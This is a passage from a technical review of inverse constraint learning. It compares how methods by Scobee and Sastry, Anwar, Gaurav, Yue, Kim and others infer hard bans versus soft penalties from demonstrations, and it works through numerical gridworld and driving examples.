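More demonstrations make the algorithm less likely to add a false constraint. Suppose x is forbidden and a fourth route, D, returns 9, the same as B, through a permitted state z. If the only recording takes B, the algorithm wrongly adds a ban on z because the ban cuts the divergence by 0.68. With three recordings from a noisily optimal expert, the chance that all of them take the same one of these two routes is about 1 in 4. With ten, it is about 1 in 500. More recordings would not correct the mistake if the traveller always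 took B out of habit.

In Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment, chance could easily explain why the algorithm marked three clear squares. If each of the 16 volunteers walked once, and each had a 10 per cent chance of crossing a particular clear square, there is a 19 per cent chance that none of them would cross it. The algorithm marks an uncrossed square only if it predicted that enough people would cross it, and 10 per cent is just enough.

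Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in more recent tests. They simulated 20 trips on a 6-by-6 grid, half by an expert who likes grass and half by one who likes rocks, and both experts had to avoid water. The algorithm didn't know which expert made which trip, and it learned their preferences along with the constraints. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also several harmless cells that neither expert had visited. Over 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05, on average 87 per cent of the cells it marked were forbidden, and it found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden cells.

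Of the four thresholds they compared on a smaller grid, the highest, 2, gave the fewest false bans. But a threshold of 2 also misses the ban on x in the three-route example, so this is not a reason to prefer it. Shah and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step. If it is too high, the algorithm misses real walls, and if it is too low, it treats cells the experts merely disliked as walls.

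### Sparsity terms in neural networks

In a continuous environment, the algorithm can't test states one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate whether each state-action pair is permitted. For a whole trajectory τ, they multiply these estimates to get a number ζ(τ) between 0 and 1. They train the network to make the demonstrations likely, and add a term to keep the number of constraints small:

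$$R=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\left|1-\zeta(\tau)\right|$$

The sum covers the expert's trajectories and trajectories sampled from the learner's current policy. The term subtracts an amount for each trajectory the network classifies as forbidden, and the constant δ sets the term's strength.

In the three-route example, this term doesn't prevent a false ban on y. If the network forbids y completely, the learner stops taking route C, so no sampled trajectory goes through y and the term is zero. The expert never goes through y either, so the objective is still highest when the network forbids both x and y. The term would penalize a partial ban, because the learner would still sometimes take route C.

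This may be one reason why sparsity terms have had limited success. In an appendix to their benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested four methods on a 7-by-7 grid with four layouts of forbidden cells. Most methods learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but in most cases they recovered a larger set of forbidden cells than the true one. Two of the methods included a term to limit the set's size, but Liu and colleagues found that this term had little effect.

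A policy can therefore match the expert even when the learned constraints forbid far too much. Anwar and colleagues first trained an Ant robot that was not allowed to move too far backwards, and their method did as well as a comparison method based on imitation learning. They then applied the learned constraints to a simpler robot that moves in a circle and to an Ant with two disabled legs. With the comparison method's constraints, these robots never broke the true rule, but they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraints at all. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the comparison method had forbidden too much. With their own method's constraints, both robots performed as well as the expert. They ablated two other parts of their method but not the sparsity term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed to the success.

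Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. When they trained their constraint network on a single task, it learned walls that didn't exist and that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible.

Not every method favours small sets. Zhang and colleagues add a term that pulls the value of the learned constraint towards zero at the states the expert visits. Since zero is the edge of the permitted region, this favours a boundary close to the expert's path. The term helps if the expert usually operates near the limit, but makes the forbidden region too large if the expert stays well inside it.

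### Real constraints that a small set leaves out

Preferring small sets makes sense if most states are harmless and the observer wants a robot that can do new tasks. However, a minimal set includes only constraints that noticeably change the expert's behaviour, so it leaves out real rules that don't. Missing the rule against the diagonal move, for example, does no harm on the original task. But if a new task started in the bottom-right corner and ended in the top-left, the most direct path would run diagonally up and to the left, and the inferred constraints would not stop a robot from taking it.

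The method also works poorly when the forbidden states form a group. People can't walk through any square a building occupies, but forbidding a few squares along its edge may be enough to explain why they walk around it. The smallest set of constraints then leaves the interior open. An observer who knows that obstacles are solid would forbid the interior too, but counting constraints doesn't provide that knowledge. A single feature such as "inside the building" would solve the problem if the observer had thought to include it.

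How much a missed constraint matters depends on the situation. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a robot choosing between two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. If the robot wrongly believes both bridges are forbidden, it fails its task. If it wrongly believes both are permitted, the lion eats it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* therefore cautiously treats only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour as safe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited in this way may do very badly on new tasks. They also consider exact recovery of the constraint too strong a goal, because it requires estimating the constraint even in states the learner would have no reason to enter.

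### A ban and a penalty mark the same state

A preference for small sets helps the observer decide whether to include y, but it does little to settle whether x is forbidden or just carries a penalty. In both cases the observer marks one state, and a penalty needs only one more number. At β = 1, the fit is nearly the same too:

| Explanation | States marked | Divergence from 20 trips on B |
|---|---|---|
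| Ban on x | 1 | 0.018 |
| Penalty of 10 on x | 1 | 0.018 |
| Penalty of 5 on x | 1 | 0.036 |
| Penalty of 2 on x | 1 | 0.327 |

With the algorithm's threshold of 0.1, the ban counts as a better fit than a penalty only if the penalty is below about 3.2. Any larger penalty counts as fitting equally well.

Scobee and Sastry motivate hard constraints partly by arguing that a simple reward plus a set of constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward function alone. This argument is good against a reward learned from scratch, which might need a separate value for each of the 81 cells on their grid, but weak against the same simple reward with a penalty on one cell.

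It is also not clear that a penalty should be considered more complex because it requires an extra number. A ban is equivalent to an infinite penalty, so both explanations can be written as one state and one value. Which explanation the observer favors also depends on the prior probabilities. If the observer considers a ban and ten penalties of different sizes, and gives all eleven equal weight, the penalties together start out ten times as likely as the ban. If the observer instead gives half the weight to the ban and half to the penalties as a group, the two start out equally likely. If all ten penalties are large, the demonstrations barely change the odds in either case.

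*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that when rewards and constraints are learned together, many combinations produce the same trajectories. An observer therefore needs a way to choose among them. Preferring the fewest forbidden states is one way, but it compares constraints only with each other.

Scobee and Sastry's method extends easily to penalties. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to learn a penalty for each state, action or feature. In the paper's grid world, based on Scobee and Sastry's, each straight move has a reward of −4, reaching the goal has a reward of +10, and every true penalty is 50. Ignoring discounting and chance, an expert will go round a penalised cell unless the detour takes at least 13 extra straight moves. If the detour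 is shorter, the expert makes the same deliberate choices as it would if the cell were banned, and enters the cell only by accident, since one action in ten fails and becomes a random move.

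## Assuming that the constraint is absolute

Most methods for inferring constraints assume that the expert obeys an absolute rule and are used only to find which states the rule forbids, so they don't try to distinguish a ban on x from a large penalty. In Scobee and Sastry's model of a noisily optimal expert, the factor $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ encodes this assumption by giving any trajectory that breaks the constraint a probability of zero, however high its reward.

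### A single violation

Under this assumption, a single trip through x rules out a ban on x, however many other trips avoid it. Suppose an expert takes B on 999 trips and A, which passes through x, on one. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm discards the ban on x because it would exclude a demonstration. A ban on y would improve the fit too little to pass the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm returns no constraints. Its model then predicts about 727 trips through x in every 1,000, although the expert made only one. A model with a penalty of 7.9 on x would predict about one.

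Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations without violations, and may otherwise learn a less restrictive set of constraints. They leave a softer version to future work, and suggest it would help when nobody has labelled the demonstrations as successes or failures.

Later work has mostly kept the requirement. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) allows each demonstration to earn somewhat less reward than the best permitted trajectory, but not to break a constraint. The paper also assumes that the known reward contains no penalty for violations, which rules out the explanation that the expert was avoiding a penalty.

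### What a record without violations can exclude

Trips that all avoid x can support a ban if the expert is noisy. With β = 1 and a penalty of λ on x, the expert takes route A with probability

$$p_\lambda=\frac{e^{10-\lambda}}{e^{10-\lambda}+e^{9}+e^{5}}$$

The chance that $N$ trips all avoid x is $(1-p_\lambda)^N$. An observer can exclude a penalty at 95 per cent confidence if this chance is below 5 per cent, which requires $p_\lambda$ to be above roughly $3/N$. The observer can therefore exclude penalties λ below about $\ln N - 0.1$.

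| Trips, none through x | Penalties excluded |
|---|---|
| 100 | below 4.5 |
| 1,000 | below 6.8 |
| 10,000 | below 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | below 13.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of trips raises the lower bound on the penalty by 2.3. Excluding a penalty of 50 would take about 6 billion trillion trips. No finite number of trips could exclude every finite penalty.

The evidence comes entirely from the expert's mistakes, so a more careful expert provides less of it:

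| Expert | Excluded after 100 trips | Excluded after 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | below 7.7 | below 17.0 |
| β = 1 | below 4.5 | below 9.1 |
| β = 2 | below 2.7 | below 5.1 |
| β = 10 | below 1.3 | below 1.8 |
| perfectly optimal | below 1 | below 1 |

A perfectly optimal expert never takes A once the penalty exceeds 1, so further trips provide no more evidence. They can provide evidence if the expert is assumed to be noisy, an assumption that Liu and colleagues' survey calls bounded rationality.

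The observer also has to know how noisy the expert is. If all 100 trips take B, the expert may have β = 1, which gives a bound of 4.5, or may be a perfect optimiser, which gives a bound of 1. Trips through y would help the observer estimate the noise. An expert with β = 1 and no rule about y takes route C on about 180 trips in 10,000. But an expert with β = 0.5 and a penalty of 4 on y would take C equally often, so the share of trips on C does not determine the noise level by itself.

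The calculation also requires a complete record. If someone deletes the trips through x before the observer sees the data, the remaining trips avoid x under any hypothesis, so their number is no evidence for a ban. Researchers do filter demonstrations this way. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained experts under known constraints, monitored each run for violations, and by default kept only the runs without any. In an appendix on environments with chance events, Scobee and Sastry assume that the demonstrations were selected because they obey the constraints.

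Bayes' rule doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the observer has to assume how likely each penalty size is. Suppose a ban and a penalty start out equally likely, and the penalty's size follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, which makes small penalties more likely than large ones. After 10,000 trips without a visit to x, the ban is only about 2.9 times as likely as the penalty. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 2.3 trillion such trips.

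### Classifiers that charge a finite cost

Neural methods start from the same absolute rule but only approximate it. Anwar and colleagues limit their method to hard constraints, which they consider a mild restriction because safety rules and physical laws are often hard. They replace the indicator with a neural classifier whose sigmoid output never quite reaches 0 or 1.

The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the resulting model as a penalised reward. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the classifier's estimate that an action is permitted. In an environment without chance, the probability of a trajectory is then

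$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(R(\xi)+w\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\ln\phi(s,a)\Big)$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. The cost of each step is $-\ln\phi(s,a)$, which is close to zero if the classifier is confident that the step is permitted and large if it is confident that the step is forbidden. The cost is infinite only if $\phi$ is exactly 0. With $w=1$ and β = 1, the classifier's output for x translates into a penalty as follows:

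| Output for x | Equivalent penalty | Share of trips through x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.27% |
| exactly 0 | infinite | 0% |

Anwar and colleagues' experiments and the benchmark both include a comparison method that adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward. Both papers describe this as a penalty of minus infinity on forbidden actions. That is true of an ideal classifier, but a classifier with a sigmoid output always gives a finite penalty.

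Anwar and colleagues' own method trains the policy differently. The cost of a trajectory is 1 minus the product of the classifier's outputs along it, and the policy must keep the average cost below a small budget. The budget can't be zero, because no policy would satisfy it. Even a harmless ten-step trajectory has a cost of about 0.01 if the classifier rates each step at 0.999. With a positive budget, the constraint is soft, and the method enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, which again amounts to a finite penalty.

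This softening helps when the record contains violations. For the expert who takes A once in 1,000 trips, the best-fitting output for x under the formula above is about 0.0004, so the classifier still marks x as something to avoid. But when Liu and colleagues deliberately included violating demonstrations in their benchmark, performance worsened as the share of violations rose, and the most robust method declined sharply at 80 per cent.

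### Constraints that hold on average

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues drop the assumption that the constraint is absolute. They learn a limit on cost that the expert has to meet only on average, such as 3 units of energy per trip.

Gaurav and colleagues' procedure alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the highest reward under the current constraint and adds it to a list. The second changes the cost function to raise the lowest cost of any policy on the list as far as possible, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. In the three-route example, the first policy takes route A, so the second step puts a cost on x. Gradually, the policies on the list come to exceed the limit, except for one that behaves like the expert. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the expert's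 behaviour if the expert's policy is the only one that earns the best permitted return.

The version they ran replaces the cheapest policy on the list with a weighted mixture of all of them, which is easier to optimise but loses the guarantee. They compared it with Anwar and colleagues' method and with the method that adds the classifier's logarithm to the reward. The table gives the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints, averaged over five random seeds, in two grid worlds and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole:

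| Method | Grid A | Grid B | Cart, move right | Cart, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm added to reward | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Soft constraint | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The soft-constraint method also came closest to the expert's behaviour in all four tasks, although in grid B and the first cart task its lead over the simpler method was much smaller than the variation between seeds. On recordings of real highway traffic, the other two methods assigned a high cost to more of the speeds and distances that drivers had chosen than the soft-constraint method did. Gaurav and colleagues caution that if the expert's behaviour is suboptimal, their method would probably find some other constraint that makes it look optimal.

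Behaviour does not determine both the cost and the threshold of a soft constraint, because multiplying them by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is allowed. A cost of 1 at x with a threshold of 0.2 allows route A on one trip in five, and so does a cost of 5 with a threshold of 1. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the threshold and learn only the cost. A hard constraint has a threshold of zero, which stays zero when the cost is rescaled, so the size of the learned cost does not measure how serious a violation is.

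Fixing the threshold loses no generality as long as the learned cost can take any value, but the network in their experiments keeps it between 0 and 1, so a single step at x can cost at most 1. With no discounting and a threshold of 0.1, which they used for the highway data, the learned constraint would allow route A on up to one trip in ten, even if the expert never takes it. A smaller threshold would reduce the error.

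A threshold of zero doesn't always mean a ban. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets the threshold to zero for every constraint and allows negative costs. If a trip through x has a cost of 0.8 and any other trip has a cost of −0.2, an average cost of zero or less allows x on up to one trip in five.

Li and colleagues' method learns from people who compare pairs of trajectories and label each one safe or unsafe, rather than from demonstrations. This gives the observer information about x that the trips along B lack, but a ranking alone doesn't determine the size of the cost. Suppose nine trips out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 5. If the tenth had a cost of 50 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the average would rise from 0.5, which satisfies a threshold of 1, to 5, which doesn't. Li and colleagues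 argue that this matters in practice because one accident often leads to others, so a few trips have very high costs. The standard model for learning from comparisons tends to underestimate the average cost in such cases. They correct for this by training the network to give unsafe trips a cost well above the threshold.

### Learned penalties

Glazier and colleagues subtract an unknown penalty, called the residual reward, from the nominal reward and adjust it until the model matches the demonstrations. They raise the penalty on a state if the model predicts more visits to it than the demonstrations contain, and lower it if the model predicts fewer.

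If the expert takes A once in 1,000 trips, the algorithm settles at the penalty of 7.9. If the expert never takes A, the penalty keeps rising, because any finite penalty still implies some visits to x. The increases shrink as the predicted visits become rarer. At β = 1 and a step size of 1, the penalty reaches about 7.9 after 1,000 updates and 14.8 after a million. The reported penalty then depends on when the researcher stops the algorithm, and is little evidence of how much reward the expert would give up to avoid x.

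To compare their penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert them into probabilities that a state is constrained:

$$\zeta=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{penalty}-\sigma}{\sigma}\right)$$

σ is a pooled standard deviation of the nominal and learned rewards. A penalty of zero gives ζ = 0.27, a penalty of σ gives 0.5, and a penalty of 3σ gives 0.88. The formula measures how large the penalty is relative to the other rewards, not the probability that the expert would never accept it. A state with a high ζ can therefore still have a finite penalty.

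They first ran the method on Scobee and Sastry's grid, where the true constraints were hard and the dynamics were deterministic. With a state counted as constrained when ζ was at least 0.6, the method did better than the greedy algorithm with few demonstrations and about as well with many. They then used random grids in which every true penalty was 50 and actions sometimes failed. Both false and missed constraints became much rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. These tests show that the method finds the right states, but not whether it can distinguish a penalty of 50 from a hard constraint.

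Bayesian methods give a range of penalties. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a Bayesian method by Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) that estimates the constrained states and the size of the penalty together. With a record of trips along B, the estimated size would depend mostly on the prior. After 10,000 trips without a visit to x, an exponential prior with a mean of 10 gives an average penalty of about 21, and one with a mean of 50 gives about 61.

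*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) also assigns a penalty to each violation, and it uses preferences between demonstrations. If a user ranks a trip through x below a trip through y, the observer learns something about the relative severity of x and y that no set of trips along B could show.

### Where each assumption fits

Physical limits are the clearest case for an absolute rule. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a car's engine can't accelerate it faster than 4 metres per second squared whatever the reward, so it is correct to assign zero probability to faster acceleration.

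They also argue that a requirement such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty. A penalty implies that some gain in travel time would justify a collision, and a designer may not want a car to weigh the two at all. A ban also still applies when the rewards change, while a penalty may no longer be large enough to prevent collisions.

Even a careful driver has some small probability of hitting someone, so a rule that allows no risk of collision would forbid driving. Gaurav and colleagues make the same objection to hard constraints in general, because the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero in an environment with chance events. Liu and colleagues' survey includes the alternative of forbidding an action only if its chance of leading to a forbidden state exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, a driver could take an icy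 road with a 1 per cent chance of skidding into x, but could not drive into x on purpose.

Penalties suit experts who accept a violation when enough is at stake. Glazier and colleagues open by asking whether people should break the speed limit in an emergency. A model that treats the limit as absolute would give zero probability to a driver speeding to the hospital. Glazier and colleagues used simulated experts in their experiments and left tests with human decision makers to future work, so their results don't show whether people trade off rules this way.

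Whether to treat a speed limit as an absolute constraint or a penalty depends on what the observer wants to know. To predict traffic, the observer needs to know how much time drivers must save before they speed, and a penalty can represent that. To build a car that obeys the law, the observer needs the limit itself, because speeding is illegal no matter how much time it saves. The observer can read that limit from a road sign instead of inferring it from recordings.

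## Checking the explanation in a second environment

A ban on x and a penalty of 1.5 on x both keep the expert on route B when the routes return 10, 9 and 5. Liu and colleagues' survey distinguishes them by lowering route B's return to 8 while keeping route A's at 10.

| Environment | A | A minus the penalty | B | Route with a ban | Route with a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8.5 | 9 | B | B |
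| Changed | 10 | 8.5 | 8 | B | A |

The survey states this in general form, where the penalty is 1 + η and route B's return drops by 2η. The case above is η = 0.5. For large penalties in the three-route example, raising A's return works better, because lowering B's return far enough would send the expert to route C. To test a penalty of 50, the observer has to raise A's return above 59.

A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose roadworks add one step to the start of route B and the rewards stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's return falls from 9 to 8.1, below A's 8.5, so the penalised expert switches to A.

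### Raising the stakes

Let D be the amount by which A's task return exceeds B's, and let λ be the amount the penalty subtracts from A's return. If the expert still takes B, λ is at least D. If the expert takes A, there is no ban, and λ is at most D.

Suppose the observer keeps B's return at 9 and raises A's in steps, first with an expert whose penalty is 30 and then with an expert who obeys a ban.

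| D | Expert with a penalty of 30 | Conclusion | Expert with a ban | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | λ ≥ 1 | B | λ ≥ 1 |
| 10 | B | λ ≥ 10 | B | λ ≥ 10 |
| 100 | A | no ban, 10 ≤ λ ≤ 100 | B | λ ≥ 100 |
| 1,000 | A | nothing new | B | λ ≥ 1,000 |

Once the first expert has accepted, the observer can narrow the range for the penalty by trying the midpoint each time. The expert accepts at 55 and 32.5 and refuses at 21.25, so the penalty is between 21.25 and 32.5. Six more trials would locate it to within 0.2. With a noisily optimal expert, the observer needs many trips at each value of D, and the penalty is the value of D at which the expert takes A and B equally often.

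The second expert refuses at every value, but this never proves a ban. After a refusal at D = 1,000,000, a penalty of 1,000,001 still explains every trip. Changing the dynamics as well does not help, because in any finite environment, every penalty above some threshold leads to the same behaviour as a hard constraint. For a finite list of environments, any penalty above the largest of these thresholds fits all the trips.

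An observer may not need to prove that the expert follows a hard constraint, though. If a robot will never face a D above 500, an expert's refusal at 1,000 settles how the robot should behave, because the ban and every penalty not yet ruled out give the same route. The observer does need to test a D at least as high as any the robot will face.

The observer can also use risk to test for large penalties without offering large rewards. Suppose a new road returns 1 more than B but has a 1 per cent chance of a skid into x. An expert with a penalty of λ expects to lose 0.01λ to the skid, so if the expert refuses the road, λ is at least 100. An expert who takes the road is not following a strict ban on x, but may still be following a rule against entering x on purpose, or one that allows a small chance of entering it.

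These tests all assume that the observer knows the task rewards in every environment and that the expert knows about the change. An expert who hasn't heard that A now returns 1,009 will stay on B, just like an expert who knows that the bridge on route A has collapsed.

Most observers must use whatever environments they find, but some methods let the learner choose. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the choice of environment to get information about the reward from the expert. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then choose the dynamics that most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which significantly reduces the number of demonstrations they need. Both papers infer rewards, not constraints, but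 choosing the midpoint in the stakes test follows the same idea.

### Soft constraints under two rewards

A second environment is more informative when the constraint is soft. Suppose the expert may go through x on at most one trip in five. With D = 1, the expert takes route A on 20 per cent of trips, which a penalty can explain only if it is exactly 1. With D = 2, the expert still takes A on 20 per cent of trips, but the penalty would have to be exactly 2, so no single penalty explains both records.

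*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that a penalty shared across tasks may not exist. Its example has two actions, each of which the agent may take at most half the time, so the agent has to take both equally often whatever the rewards. If both actions earn 1 in the first task, this policy is optimal only if the penalty treats them equally. If they earn 0 and 1 in the second task, the penalty has to favour the first action by 1, so no single penalty works for both tasks. This argument doesn't apply to hard constraints, because a large enough penalty works for any finite number of tasks.

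### Using a learned penalty or a learned ban elsewhere

Yue and colleagues studied what happens when a robot uses what it learned in one environment (the source) in another (the target). They compared a reward correction, which acts as a penalty, with a cost function, which acts as a ban when the threshold is zero.

In one example, an agent crosses a grid of two columns and five rows to reach a goal worth 10, and one cell on the direct path is forbidden. With a discount factor of 0.7, a penalty of 3 on that cell is enough to make the agent go around it. In the second environment, the goal is worth 20 and 30 per cent of moves are random in four cells.

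| Value at the point of choice | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden step, without the penalty | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Forbidden step, with a penalty of 3 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Detour | 2.4 | 4.0 |

In the source environment, the forbidden step is worth 2.5 more than the detour, not counting the penalty, so a penalty of 3 is enough to deter the agent. In the target environment, the step is worth about 5.8 more, so the agent enters the forbidden cell despite the penalty.

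Their theorem on when penalties fail generalises this. Under the corrected reward, the expert's action in the source is worth more than the forbidden one by some margin, here 0.5. The penalised agent takes the forbidden action in the target if the move raises that action's value, relative to the expert's action, by more than this margin and also makes it worth more than every other action. The values can shift because the rewards or the dynamics change, or because the agent acts differently later on. In the three-route example, the margin is also 0.5 (9 − 8.5), and lowering B's return by 1 exceeds it.

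A penalty of 20 would have left a margin of 17.5 in the source grid and kept the agent out of the cell in the target too, so the theorem doesn't show that every penalty fails. But a learner can't determine from the source demonstrations how large a margin it will need.

A ban avoids this problem, because with a threshold of zero any positive cost excludes an action, however large the reward. Yue and colleagues' safety lemma guarantees that, in the target environment, the learned cost function keeps the agent from actions that would have earned more than the expert's in both environments. They call this set of actions the overlap. The turn towards x is in the overlap, because it has an advantage of 1 in the original environment and 2 in the changed one.

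Yue and colleagues assume that the overlap is not empty, but it may still leave out some forbidden actions. Suppose y is also banned and route C's return rises from 5 to 12 in the target. The turn towards y then has an advantage of 3 over B, up from −4 in the source. It isn't in the overlap, so its learned cost is zero under Yue and colleagues' lemma about feasible costs. A robot with the learned ban would avoid x but drive through y.

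A robot could avoid forbidden states by blocking everything the expert didn't do, but that isn't enough for a good policy. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how much performance is lost by using the learned cost function in the target environment. The bound is tighter when the two environments have similar dynamics and the learned cost is accurate. It also requires every policy to visit every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency, which is a strong condition.

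### The four gridworlds

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four 7-by-7 grids, with three random seeds per test. The agent started in a corner, could move in eight directions, and had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells, each of which had a cost of 1. In the source environments, 5 per cent of moves were random and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the target environments, 10 per cent of moves were random and the reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids respectively.

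In the source environments, the penalty method settled on a good policy sooner. In the target environments, the policies with learned penalties had costs above zero, while those with learned cost functions converged to zero cost and the expert's reward.

Raising the goal's reward makes the penalty fail because it raises D. Suppose a shortcut through forbidden cells takes six moves and the permitted path takes eight. With a discount factor of 0.7, the shortcut is worth an extra 0.06 when the goal is worth 1, 0.12 when it is worth 2, 0.42 when it is worth 7 and 0.90 when it is worth 15. A penalty just large enough for the source would be far too small for the last grid. All four tests raised the reward. Lowering it would have reduced the shortcut's advantage, so the same penalty would still have been large enough.

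A smaller change also caused problems in a continuous task, where the simulated Half Cheetah robot had to stay out of a blocked region behind it. The target environment multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The learned penalty reached zero violations faster than the learned cost function in the source environment, but it did not prevent violations in the target, where the cost function did better.

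In an appendix, Yue and colleagues ran something close to the stakes test on the first grid, with a soft constraint and a threshold of 0.015. They changed only the goal's reward:

| Goal reward in the target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost function | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

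A learned cost function can also fail under a soft constraint if the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues describe a cell with a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8 and discounting left out, both costs rule out a path that always enters the cell. If the step into the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, the learned expected cost drops to 0.765, which is below the threshold. The true expected cost is 0.9, so the path still breaks the constraint.

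Cost functions also take more data to learn. With γ at 0.7, as in these grids, the larger of Yue and colleagues' two sample bounds is about 11 times the smaller, and the extra samples are used to estimate each action's reward advantage.

### If the expert's rule is really a penalty

In all of these experiments the true rule was a constraint, so a policy that entered a forbidden cell counted as a failure. If the expert in the three-route example instead has a penalty of 1.5 on x, the best choice in the changed environment is route A, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. A robot that has learned a ban takes route B, which is worth 8, or 0.5 less.

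The table gives the result for three possible true rules, with A returning 10 and B returning 8. All three fit the original trips.

| True rule | Robot learned | Robot's route | Value to the expert | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 | penalty of 1.5 | A | 8.5 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | ban | B | 8 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | penalty of 1.5 | A | 7 | 1 |
| Penalty of 3 | ban | B | 8 | 0 |
| Ban | penalty of 1.5 | A | breaks the rule | no finite value |
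| Ban | ban | B | 8 | 0 |

Even when the expert's rule is a penalty, a learned penalty is therefore reliable only if it is the right size. The source demonstrations show only that the penalty is at least 1, so they give no particular reason to think that a learned value of 1.5 is correct.

The two mistakes also differ in how much the robot can lose. A robot that wrongly learns a ban loses D − λ when D is larger than the penalty. The original trips imply that λ is at least 1, so this loss is at most D − 1, which is 1 in the changed environment. A robot whose penalty is too small loses λ − D, which has no upper limit because the true penalty has none. An observer who has only the original trips and cares about the worst case should therefore choose the ban. However, the loss from a wrong ban grows with D. If A returned 109 and B returned 9, a robot with a ban would give up 98.5 to avoid a penalty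 of 1.5.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

An observer can sometimes see experts do several tasks in the same place, under the same rules but with different rewards. The extra tasks help most with states such as y, which the expert had no reason to visit in the original task. Suppose that in a second task route C returns 12 and the others still return 10 and 9. If the expert takes C, y is permitted. If the expert stays on B, something is keeping it away from y as well as x.

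Kim and colleagues train a single constraint on data from all the tasks, whose rewards are known. In their maze, this removed the false walls that came from training on one task, and the network approximately recovered the real ones. Averaging ten separately trained networks, or taking their maximum, did not work.

Kim and colleagues also show that identifying a constraint exactly takes as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, because a cost function has one number for each pair. The constraint has to keep each of these experts from getting a higher reward, and no policy can be a mixture of the others. A grid of 81 cells with eight actions would need 648 such policies, so they also prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will, on average, keep violations low on new tasks from the same distribution.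 This guarantee doesn't cover a new task with much higher stakes than the distribution usually produces.

Their method gives each task its own multiplier, so it doesn't need to find one penalty for all tasks. As a result, the fit doesn't show whether one penalty would have been enough, which the observer needs to know to tell a penalty from a ban.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* compares its method, which permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, with several versions of IRL, including one that was given the true rewards and learned a shared penalty. The tests used 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit ten of the cells. The researchers evaluated the policies on the original tasks, on new goals, and in a grid without the random moves that occurred during training. Their method was safe in all three settings, and no IRL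 version was safe in any of them.

The researchers also simulated a road junction. They trained on cars turning left and right, then asked for a policy that drove straight on. Separately, they trained among very defensive drivers and evaluated among aggressive ones. Their method stayed safe in both tests, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns, and sometimes it found no usable policy and the car waited at the junction. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the IRL policies usually avoided them. However, these policies ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

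### Forbidden sets that depend on the dynamics

A learned ban can also be wrong in a new environment if the dynamics change. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that a constraint learner recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the states that count as failure. Control theorists call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

A car that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a careful driver in this car is never 40 metres from a wall at that speed. An observer would mark that state as forbidden, although the driver's only rule is not to hit the wall. A rule against hitting the wall and a rule against entering any state from which a crash is unavoidable lead to the same optimal policies, so demonstrations with this car can't show which rule the driver follows. A car that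 brakes twice as hard needs only 25 metres to stop, and the learned ban would make it slow down much earlier than it has to.

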